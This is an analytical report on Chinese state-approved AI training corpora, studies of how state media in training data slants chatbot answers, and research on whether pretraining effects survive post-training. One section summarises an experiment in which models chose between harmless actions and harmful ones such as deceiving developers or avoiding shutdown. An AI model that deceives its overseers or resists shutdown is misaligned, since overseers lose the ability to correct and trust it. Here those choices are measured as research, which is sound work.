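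| Chinese Basic AI Corpus | 50 billion tokens | 0.8% |
| WanJuan, first release | 1 terabyte of text, perhaps 250 billion tokens | 4% |
| WanJuan Silk Road | 312.7 billion tokens | 5% |
| AoCang | 150 million papers, plus patents and books | Perhaps 18% for the papers alone |

The last figure assumes that AoCang holds the full text of its papers, at 7,000 tokens each. If it holds mainly abstracts, the total is far lower.

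None of these corpora is big enough to train a large general model on its own. The Decoder wrote that the 50-billion-token set was too small for this, since Meta had used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, but that developers could mix it with other data or use it to align a model.

Developers could give the 50-billion-token set extra weight in pretraining by repeating it. Seven passes, the most that the Olmo 3 team gave its best pages, would add 350 billion tokens, about 6% of the enlarged mixture.

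The set also looks much bigger beside the Chinese text that some models use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models released in November, lists 78 billion tokens in its Chinese portion, against 753 billion in French. Adding the Chinese Basic AI Corpus once would make it 39% of the Chinese total:

50 ÷ (78 + 50) = 0.39

The Chinese Basic AI Corpus is larger than all the data Olmo 3 used for post-training. The 320,000 question-and-answer pairs from People's Daily Online suit this stage especially well because they already have the form of a user's question and an approved reply.

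A small corpus can also be used for retrieval, in which software picks passages from the corpus for the model to read before it answers. The size of the corpus then hardly matters as long as it contains a passage on the subject. The operator can also change the official line easily, by replacing documents instead of retraining the model. In 2024, the CAC's research institute announced a chatbot that draws on a collection of official texts, including Xi Jinping's political thought.

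In June 2026 a People's Daily subsidiary and the software group Kingsoft launched an AI machine for Party bodies, government departments and state-owned companies. It combines the People's Daily corpus with Kingsoft's own model to draft, proofread and lay out official documents. An approved corpus is fairly uncontroversial here, because civil servants are supposed to follow the official wording when they write circulars. It would matter more if a public chatbot used the same corpus without revealing where its answers came from.

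### The plan for high-quality datasets

The National Data Administration, the agency in charge of China's data policy, wants datasets like these for much of the economy. Its plan of 3 June 2026 sets out six groups of measures to expand supply, improve data labelling, raise quality, put datasets to use, manage them, and make money from them (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions*, 2026). By the end of 2028, the agency wants a range of datasets that have proved useful in practice across key sectors.

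The National Data Administration's April draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), covered 18 sectors. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, counts 19 in the later version, from farming and energy to healthcare and public security, and five newer areas such as self-driving vehicles. The added sector is social credit, a system that pools official records on whether people and companies comply with the law. The plan shrank in other respects, and Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) suggests that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property.

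China had over 35,000 high-quality datasets, totalling 400 petabytes, in June 2025, according to official figures that Hoffman cites. Gao Kang (2025) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, that the country had more than 100,000 by the end of that year, totalling over 890 petabytes. Those 890 petabytes are some 37,000 times the size of Olmo 3's entire training mixture, which would take up about 24 terabytes. Nearly all of the Chinese data must be images, video, sensor readings and other records, with very little prose.

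This fits the plan's mainly industrial purpose. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues in *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) that frontier developers have largely exhausted the open web, so the scarce data are now those inside companies and machines. The draft plan calls, for example, for datasets on robots' movements and for experts to label data in their own fields. Machine data such as vibration records from a wind turbine contain no views on political topics like Taiwan.

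The political requirements are mostly in technical standards from August 2025. The standards define a high-quality dataset partly by its "correct" viewpoint and exclude content that violates socialist core values, as the rules for generative AI services do. Hoffman argues that the government has built political control into the definition of quality and into the systems for tracking and sharing data.

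This concern is reasonable, but the plan barely covers the text that would matter most for a chatbot's politics. The standards divide datasets into general knowledge, which comes from encyclopedias and internet platforms, and two levels of industry knowledge. The draft plan covers only the industry levels. Datasets on education, culture and tourism could still convey a view of the nation's history, and the plan also covers official documents, which count as industry knowledge. For the other sectors, Hoffman's worries about surveillance seem more relevant than any effect on a model's values.

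### Why local governments hold back

Local governments own much of the text that officials would like to use, such as policy documents, guides to public services and transcripts of helpline calls. Wang, He and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, studied why so little of it becomes available for training. The researchers, two of them affiliated with Fudan University, held 14 focus groups in an unnamed provincial capital in eastern China. They also took part in the city's work on corpora between March and August 2025. They sorted the obstacles into four groups: officials do not understand, do not want to, cannot, and do not dare.

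Many officials did not understand what a corpus was. They confused corpora with datasets and knowledge bases, and regarded everyday written records as a by-product to keep on file. One said the city had worked hard to put its data into structured tables and then found that AI doesn't necessarily need them.

Officials also had little incentive to prepare text, which takes a lot of labour and rarely counts in performance reviews. At a hospital, people without the necessary medical knowledge labelled the data instead of doctors. Companies that wanted public data had to apply for authorisation, which took three to six months at best and sometimes nearly a year.

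Even willing departments often could not do it. They lacked tools and trained staff, and used the same word in different senses. When a policy changed, one department needed several days to update its material.

The last obstacle was fear of blame. Departments had no clear definition of sensitive content and did not know who should remove it. Companies were also nervous about compliance. One said that the unclear rules hung over it like a sword, and that it either did not dare to buy data or bought data it did not dare to use.

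Wang and colleagues argue that each problem leads to the next. Officials who don't see the value of a corpus have no motive to build one, so they don't develop the skills to check one, which makes releasing one riskier. The researchers recommend clearer definitions, rewards, shared tools and protection for officials who make honest mistakes.

The study covers one city, and one of its authors works for the data centre of Hangzhou, itself an eastern provincial capital. But the city is a leader in digital government and has already collected material from more than 70 official websites, so most other cities are probably further behind. The obstacles may also affect which official text reaches developers. A Party newspaper's articles have already passed political review, while a helpline transcript, which may record citizens' complaints, has not. If officials avoid risk, developers will get more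 text like the newspaper articles.

### Datasets for other countries

China also offers its data abroad. The National Data Administration's plan calls for sharing datasets worldwide, according to Pierson and Wang, and in July 2026 China pledged data to help dozens of developing countries build their own AI systems. The April draft was vaguer. It encouraged dataset builders to join the "global data ecosystem" and public-interest bodies to release basic datasets as public goods. People's Daily Online says it is helping countries in the global South build local corpora, in response to a United Nations initiative.

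Supporters present this as development aid and as a correction to the dominance of English. Yu and colleagues say they want to help speakers of languages that current models serve poorly. In 2023, a team at the Beijing Institute of Technology found that ChatGPT, answering in Chinese, had described the basketball player Yao Ming as a woman and confused two classic novels. The team also objected that ChatGPT made biased comments about China and did not refuse political questions about it. A government can address both the factual errors and the political complaints with the same corpus.

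Some Chinese writers openly link AI to international influence. Li Dong, who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (2024) that China must build corpora to gain the initiative in international public opinion. Li wants these corpora to be free, open to the world and politically correct in direction. The proposal is not government policy, but it shows that a corpus can be both open and intended to persuade. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the People's Daily in 2025 that whoever leads in AI would gain "greater discourse power on the international stage", as quoted by Colville, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy.

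Western analysts stress the risks. Colville told Pierson and Wang that exporting data gives authoritarian states more power over a chatbot's values. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also sees a commercial motive, because countries that build on Chinese technology will find it hard to switch away from it.

The choice of languages supports both interpretations. Thai fits the stated aim of helping underserved speakers, but Russian is among the most common languages on the web. Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Hungarian together look more like diplomatic priorities. The content is less clearly propaganda. Most of the Vietnamese text, for instance, presumably comes from Vietnamese websites, so it reflects what people in Vietnam publish under their own government's censorship. The Chinese curators' influence would lie mainly in what they removed. A researcher who had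 the sensitive-word list could estimate that influence by running the same web pages through the pipeline with and without the list.

There is little evidence that foreign developers train on these corpora. Pierson and Wang say that developers could use WanJuan but name none abroad who do. K2-Horizon took its Arabic text from the data for Jais, an Arabic model family, and from FineWeb2-HQ, an open web corpus. Its Russian text also came from FineWeb2-HQ. *ViTco*, a 2026 collection of 166 million Vietnamese documents, combines four public corpora, none of them WanJuan. *ViTco* also considered two others, and describes a set of 61 million documents as the largest Vietnamese corpus on the sharing site Hugging Face. WanJuan's Vietnamese part has 81 million documents. The *Thai-English Corpus* (2026) lists ten sources, and WanJuan is not one of them.

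Three projects are a small sample, and a company that keeps its training data secret could be using WanJuan without anyone knowing. Convenience may partly explain the omission. The page for OpenDataLab's *WanJuan-Thai* directs users to the Shanghai laboratory's own platform for the download, while the Thai compilers took all their sources from Hugging Face. Foreign users may be more likely to encounter state-curated text by using a finished Chinese model than by using the corpora directly. Chinese models have already gained many users in developing countries, and a developer who adapts one also inherits the influence of its training data.

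## Experiments on Chinese state media in training data

The Chinese bodies that compile approved corpora have published little about how those corpora change a model's politics. The best evidence comes from six linked studies that Waight and colleagues published in Nature in May 2026. The studies concern state-coordinated media that web crawlers happened to collect, not text compiled for training.

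Five of the six studies concern China. One looks for official text in an open corpus, another looks for traces of that text in commercial models, and a third tests the effect of training a model on more of it. The other two compare commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. The sixth study extends this comparison to 37 other countries. The researchers concede in Good Authority that no single study could prove the claim, so they rely on the combination. This is reasonable if the studies have different weaknesses, and they mostly do.

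### Official wording in an open corpus

Study 1 searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training set that combines five collections of web pages. Its Chinese part has 189.5 million documents. Outsiders cannot run the same search on the training data for ChatGPT or Claude because the companies keep it secret.

The team compared these documents with two sets of official text: newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as scripted by the state, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. Software cut every text into overlapping sequences of five words and measured the overlap by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (all shared). If no sequence occurs twice in a text, the formula is:

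similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in page × sequences in article)

A page counted as a match if it scored 0.2 or above. If an official article has 400 five-word sequences, a web page of the same length must share at least 80 of them to match. A page with 1,600 sequences, perhaps because it carries several stories, must share at least 160. Two people who describe the same event independently will rarely produce 80 identical sequences, so a match is good evidence of copying. It doesn't show who copied whom, or whether the page agrees with what it quotes.

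About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents with political keywords, the rate ranged from 3% to 24% and was highest for terms about plenums, the full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Some of the 24% is due to the subject itself, because people who refer to a plenum by its formal name are often repeating an official communiqué. The reason for the high rate makes little difference to what a model learns, because it has to learn about plenums from whatever text there is.

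*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times the share from Baidu, the Chinese search company. The Wikipedia comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia's own site. In a fairer comparison, Chinese government and court websites supply 1.65% of the documents with known addresses, which is also about 41 times Wikipedia's share.

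Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matches in the training data. To remove the rest, a developer would have to compare the wording of every page with official articles, as the researchers did.

The 1.64% match rate covers only copied wording, so it omits articles in which journalists follow the official line in their own words. No search of a corpus can count the critical articles that censors kept off the web. The match rate was higher, at 2.1%, in mC4, one of the five collections in CulturaX, so a developer's choice between ordinary web collections can change how much official text a model is trained on.

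### Memorised phrases in commercial models

OpenAI or Anthropic could have removed this material before training. In Study 2, the team looked for signs that it remained by testing whether commercial models could finish official sentences. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially ones that occur often.

A statistical procedure picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state-coordinated media, and 1,000 that were distinctive of other Chinese web text. The models were given the first half of each phrase and wrote the rest, with random variation switched off. A phrase counted as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one meant inserting, deleting or replacing a number of characters under 40% of the ending's length.

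The five models in the paper completed between 3% and 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, argues that the rate would have been close to zero if the models had not encoded the phrases. This is true of an unusual sentence, but official Chinese is full of slogans, and a model could learn a slogan from many kinds of page, including one that mocks it. The 1,000 general phrases are a useful check because web text also has set expressions, such as copyright notices.

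Study 2 therefore makes it very likely that the training data of these models included official wording, but it does not measure how much. The researchers chose distinctive phrases, so a 10% completion rate does not mean that 10% of the training data is state media. A model's ability to recite a slogan also does not show that the slogan affects its answers to questions about the government.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that a later repeat of the test on ten newer models found higher rates. Larger models generally memorise more, so this is plausible, but the method also changed in ways that could raise the score. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The new scoring also accepts the best match anywhere in the output, so a longer output gives more chances of a match.

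### Adding scripted news to a model

Study 3 is the only one of the six that changes a model's training data and then measures the result. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, Meta's open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. Ideally, they would have trained two large models from scratch, one with official text and one without it.

They trained separate copies of the model on three sets of Chinese documents:

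- news that the state had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, which the state had not scripted
- general web text from CulturaX

The researchers saved each copy of the model at intervals during the further training, up to 64,000 documents, and asked each saved version political questions about China. A judge compared each answer with one from a baseline model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not on the extra documents. The "win rate" is the share of comparisons in which the further-trained model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents had no effect, the win rate should be about 50%.

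*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three sets of documents raised the win rate in Chinese, and that scripted news raised it most. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the win rate was nearly 80%.

When asked "Is China an autocracy?", for example, the original model replied in Chinese that China is an autocratic country whose power is concentrated in the central government. After training on scripted news, it replied that China is not an autocratic country, that its socialist system is a form of democracy, and that this system "fully reflects people's democracy". The researchers selected this example, and the win rate doesn't measure the size of a change. An answer that replaces "some success" with "great success" counts as a win, just like one that denies autocracy.

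Scripted news raised the win rate more than general web text or ordinary news from state-controlled media did, so the content of the documents mattered as well as their language. General web text also raised the win rate, so some of the increase comes from training on more Chinese of any kind. The effect of scripted news is the amount by which it exceeded the other two sets, which is smaller than the full rise from 50% to 80%.

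The amount of text was tiny. The 6,400 documents equal about 0.2% of the 3.1 million matches in CulturaX. If they averaged 600 tokens, they came to under 4 million tokens, against the 2 trillion on which Meta originally trained Llama 2:

(6,400 × 600) ÷ 2,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0002%

The experiment does not show that a government can sway any model by supplying 0.0002% of its corpus. The researchers warn in Good Authority that recent training data influences a model more, and here the official documents came last. In a full training run, official articles are scattered among billions of other pages, and later pages can partly undo their effect. Llama 2 had also been trained mostly on English, so it had seen little other Chinese text to offset the new material. A model trained on plenty of Chinese text would probably change less.

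The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and more than other Chinese text does. It does not establish how large the shift is when the same news makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an ordinary corpus.

Training on Chinese documents also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and in Japanese. Both share many characters, and therefore tokens, with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. Someone in Taipei or Tokyo may get answers influenced by mainland news even if every local newspaper in the corpus is independent. The effect was weaker in English than in Chinese, so the researchers could look for this difference in models whose training they could not control.

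### The same questions in Chinese and English

If official Chinese text affects answers in Chinese more than answers in English, a commercial model should answer more favourably about the Chinese government in Chinese. Study 4 tested this with nine human judges who did not know which language each answer came from. They found the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For control questions about other countries, they did so in 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

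The team then used language models as judges, which allowed a larger test with 828 questions about the leaders, institutions and political systems of six countries. Fortune (2026) gives the results for questions about China:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Of each company's two models, the more capable one shows the larger gap. If the gap came only from poor Chinese, it should shrink as models improve.

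The 52.8% figure for other countries is an average, so it could conceal differences in opposite directions. The model-judged test found that Chinese answers also tended to favour Russia and North Korea. Chinese state media are usually friendly to both governments, so the researchers' account predicts this. The result also fits the simpler idea that many people who write in Chinese see those countries differently from people who write in English.

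Researchers' questions tend to be blunt, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. Study 5 therefore used questions that people had actually asked, including 822 Chinese queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and others from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap remained, and *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports WildChat results of nearly 75% for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap was considerably smaller than with the researchers' own questions, while Sonnet's was slightly larger. The blunt questions may have exaggerated the effect for some models, but the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to be sure.

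Study 5 shows that ordinary questions can bring out the slant, but it did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Waight and colleagues worry that a chatbot hides where a message comes from. A reader of the People's Daily can see the newspaper's name and discount the article. If a model learns the same argument from the article and repeats it without naming the source, the reader has no such warning. In a passage that Fortune quotes, the researchers say this could increase "the subtlety and persuasive power of state media control". They call the process laundering. A chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources would reduce the problem if users looked at the links.

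### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so Study 6 repeated the comparison for 37 countries, using 6,051 prompts. It included only countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their language, because a government has much more influence over text in a language that few foreigners write. For example, Turkmenistan's government can affect most of what appears in Turkmen, while no single government has that much influence over text in Spanish.

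The team asked about each country in its own language and in English, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. Answers in the local language favoured those in power more in countries where the press was less free. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time in countries with the least press freedom, and 54% of the time in those with the most.

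The researchers say that this is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press also differ in other ways. Many are poorer, and several have languages with little text online. A model that writes Turkmen badly may give a short, vague answer, which could seem more favorable to the government than a detailed, critical answer in English. That would produce a gap without any influence from state news. But scarce text may also be part of how the influence works, because official news makes up a larger share of the text when few others publish.

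### State control or national feeling?

The main rival explanation is that people tend to write favourably about their own country. Chinese-language web pages might be more favourable to China than English ones even if no official had scripted any articles. A model trained on these pages would then give friendlier answers about China in Chinese, and Studies 4 and 5 would have produced the same results.

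Two of the other studies count against this as a complete explanation. In Study 3, all three sets of documents were in Chinese, but scripted news had the largest effect. In Study 6, national feeling should make Norwegian answers about Norway and Danish answers about Denmark more favorable than English ones. But for the countries with the freest media, answers in the local language differed little from English answers, and for some of these countries they were slightly less favorable.

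National feeling may still account for part of the gap in China. The general web text in Study 3 also raised the win rate, which could reflect the opinions of ordinary writers or censorship, since Chinese websites have to delete much criticism of the government. Researchers can't identify the deleted text, although they can identify scripted articles by their wording. No one could fully separate the two explanations anyway, because decades of state media have influenced what people in China think and write.

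Comparing answers in simplified and traditional Chinese might help reveal state influence, because Taiwan, which uses traditional characters, has a much freer press than the mainland. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. It scored the 7,200 answers for Chinese state propaganda and hostility to the United States, and found that bias depended on both the model and the language. But a small difference between the scripts would not rule out state influence if mainland news also affects answers in traditional Chinese, as the spillover in Study 3 suggests it might.

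The studies make a good case that state control explains some of the gap between Chinese and English, but they do not show how much.

### Can language models judge the answers?

Language models acting as judges produced most of the percentages in the six studies. In the paper, GPT-4o judged the answers of OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged those of Anthropic's. A judge trained on similar data may share the slant it is supposed to detect, or may rate its own company's models higher because of their style.

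A shared slant is less damaging here than it would be in a test of accuracy. The judge only has to pick which of two answers is more positive about a government, and it can do that whatever its own slant. The human result also helps, since the nine people's 75.3% lies within the model judges' range of 68.8% to 88.2%.

For newer models, the team replaced the single judge with a panel of six from different companies, including China's DeepSeek, and averaged their verdicts. Some of the judges are also among the models being tested, but each contributes only a sixth of the average. *Cross-National Audit* reports, however, that a single model judged DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 in the new version of the 37-country study.

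The researchers also have ties to the companies whose models they studied. Waight and colleagues disclose that two of them own interests in AI-related companies and several have received research funding from such companies. One took a job at Google DeepMind after the journal accepted the paper. But the paper's findings are unflattering to the industry, and the team has published its data and code.

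### Results for newer models

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by the end of it the companies had essentially retired the models tested. The team therefore repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit* covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The team also found the link with press freedom again.

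These results are not directly comparable with the paper's because the team changed how it treats refusals. The paper sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and they usually lost. The new version drops any question that the model refused in either language. This can change the results substantially, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%.

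Suppose a model refuses 24 of 100 questions, and its Chinese answer is the more favourable one in 60% of the remaining 76, or about 46. The new method reports 60%. Under the old one, if all the refusals were in Chinese and all of them lost, the result would be 46%. If they were all in English, it would be 70%:

(46 + 24) ÷ 100 = 0.70

Dropping refusals avoids this problem, but models probably refuse the most sensitive questions, so the remaining questions may not represent the full set.

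A more basic limit of the method is that it can only detect a slant that differs between languages, so a model that favours China in both can look neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were the more favourable ones only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. They described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase, and the legal system as fundamentally fair.

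The team therefore added a comparison between models, described in *Cross-Model Audit*. It treats each model in each language as a player in a tournament, with 18 players in all, and estimates a strength for each from the pairs that the judges compared. The chance that one answer beats another is then:

chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Compared with an average model, it would be the more favourable of the two about 98% of the time (odds of about 40 to 1).

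DeepSeek has to follow China's rules on both training data and output, so its post-training could account for much of the slant. The American models are better evidence for the effect of crawled news because Chinese regulators do not control their training.

### From crawled news to a compiled corpus

None of the six studies tests a corpus that a government compiled for training. CulturaX contains official articles because web crawlers collected them. The results alone therefore don't show that training on the People's Daily corpus or WanJuan would have the same effects.

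Study 3 is the closest to what a developer would do by continuing to pretrain a model on an approved corpus, though a large corpus would provide far more material. The People's Daily collection has 32 million texts, 5,000 times as many as the 6,400 documents that produced a win rate of nearly 80%. Its contents are probably more like scripted news than general web text. Training on it would probably make a model's answers about Chinese politics more favourable, at least before any further training. The size of the effect is unknown, because the win rate may not keep rising with the number of documents.

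The case is weaker for corpora with little political text. Nothing in the six studies suggests that AoCang's chemistry papers would change a model's answers about Xi Jinping. WanJuan's web pages are closer to the general web text in Study 3, which had a smaller effect than scripted news.

A compiled corpus could also influence a model either less or more than crawled news does. A careful curator removes duplicates, which help a model learn official wording from the open web. But a company that follows China's data standards also removes much of the criticism that crawled official news would compete with. The researchers added official text without changing the model's earlier training. None of these studies removed critical text, so they can't show what happens when a developer adds official text and removes criticism together.

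<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: I did not draw on S4, the gwern.net copy of the Nature article. The research tool had marked the article as not to be used or sought elsewhere, and I saw no answer to the researcher's question about whether the copy may be used. This section relies on the authors' own website and the other pages; the 12% figure in Study 1 comes from your brief. Missing as a result: two of the four answers to "Is China an autocracy?", the Llama 3.1 replication, the three conditions for strong influence, and several of the authors' robustness checks, which answer some of the objections raised here. I can add them if you clear the copy. -->

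## How much later training changes what the corpus taught

In the Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues added scripted news at the very end of training. But a developer who uses a state-curated corpus usually trains the model on it before post-training. The corpus's effect on users therefore depends on how much of its influence remains after post-training.

Some researchers expect later training to leave little of what the corpus taught. They assume that pretraining produces a capable but fairly neutral model, and that the developer then gives it values with a much smaller set of sample answers. If they are right, a government that wants to change a chatbot's politics can write sample dialogues and ignore the newspapers in the pretraining corpus. Others think that pretraining fixes what a model knows and which ideas it associates, and that later training mostly hides this without changing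 it. They point to evidence that models resist later training and tend to return to behaviour learned in pretraining.

To find out how much later training changes what the corpus taught, researchers need to change one stage of training and keep the other constant. They have done this for AI safety and for general opinions, but rarely for government-influenced text.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

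*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) came close to such a test, using software much simpler than a chatbot. The Chinese government has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, which has helped Baidu's encyclopedia, Baidu Baike. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it, and on sensitive pages such as those about national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the protests of 1989, the site returned an error.

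Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers (here 300 per word) that a program calculates from the words that appear nearby. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. One set of embeddings came from Baidu Baike and the other from Chinese Wikipedia, both made with the same method. For each political word, the researchers calculated a score:

score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

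They then divided the difference between the two encyclopedias by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minus sign in the table means Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

| Words about | Stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline | General praise versus criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
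| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Dissidents | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Baidu Baike associates freedom more with chaos and decline than Wikipedia does, but not more with criticism in general. The results for dissidents are mixed, probably because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. For two-thirds of the 18 dissidents and other denounced figures, Wikipedia had more pages linking to them than Baidu Baike did, despite being much smaller.

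In a second stage of training, the researchers used each set of embeddings as the starting point for programs that label news headlines as positive or negative, and trained all the programs on the same hand-labelled headlines. On more than 12,000 new headlines, the two starting points gave almost the same accuracy (82.8% for Baidu Baike and 81.6% for Wikipedia with the best type of program). But their mistakes differed. Programs that started from Baidu Baike tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively than the Wikipedia-based programs did, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. For example, one headline expressed the hope that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A human and a Wikipedia-based program labelled it positive, while the matching Baidu-based program labelled it negative.

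The slant therefore survived a second stage of training that was identical for both. However, that stage was not meant to correct the slant, whereas chatbot developers often try to change how their models discuss politics. Yang and Roberts also could not isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopedias have different writers and readers.

### Pretraining effects that survive post-training

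In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on modern language models. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding being shut down. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action before post-training. The last column covers questions for which the team had written no matching training documents.

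| Text about AI in the corpus | Main questions | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The corpus still affected their behavior afterward. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary web text.

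But the version with the bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on plenty of undesirable behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If politics works the same way, a corpus full of propaganda could make it easier for a later developer to train the model against propaganda, and a censor might find it easier to suppress dissident views in a model trained on them. Nobody has tested either possibility, but the effect of a corpus can change direction in post-training.

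The experiment also suggests that adding text can do more than removing it. Removing the 9.3% of pretraining data that the filter flagged cut harmful choices from 45% to 31%, while adding 1% of new text cut them to 9%. A government might therefore get more from supplying documents than from banning them. The comparison exaggerates what ordinary publications could achieve, though, because the team generated about 2,800 documents for each test question, far more than a party newspaper would write to answer one question.

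Adding good examples only late in pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many examples throughout. This matters for governments that adapt foreign models through continued pretraining.

The main weakness is that the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the behaviour being tested was deception by an AI. A developer who wrote sample answers about deception might have closed the gap. The team also trained each version only once, because each took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

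### Post-training can change opinions quickly

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) varied the later training of four pretrained models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When the researchers checked 100 answers, they agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

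The first step of post-training, in which a model imitates sample answers, had a large and early effect. The researchers trained one group of models on WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and another on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first 9% of the training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. The models copied the stance of the samples, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions, and their effect on answers about immigration was unintended.

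The next step, training on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed less, because the two answers in a pair tended to differ in style rather than opinion. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers made 9,453 pairs with opposite opinions, another method raised support for immigration by 53 points. So a fairly small set of examples can change a model's stated opinion considerably if someone designs it to.

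The experiment does not show what pretraining contributed, a question Bhatia and colleagues leave to later work. Ceron and colleagues were able to study both pretraining and post-training in Olmo 3. Before any post-training, the model's positions on eight policy issues already closely matched those in its pretraining documents, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. After the first step of post-training, its positions correlated at 0.96 with the data for that step. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match mostly forms during pretraining.

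This is reasonable, but both sets of data lean left. The pretraining data had fewer than two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the sample answers had more than six. The study therefore can't show which stage would have more influence if the two conflicted. They might well conflict if, for example, an American company post-trained a model that had learned from the People's Daily corpus.

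Post-training often leads models to give neutral answers rather than switch sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares three model families before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Among answers that were neither neutral nor unsure, Gemma's agreement score barely changed, from 67.8% to 68.2%.

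Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for an explanation inside one Llama model. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam measured where 84 unfinished sentences fell along this direction. Their positions spanned a range of 1.75 before post-training and 0.40 afterwards. The original model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but said that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described Medicare for All neutrally and offered arguments for and against abortion access.

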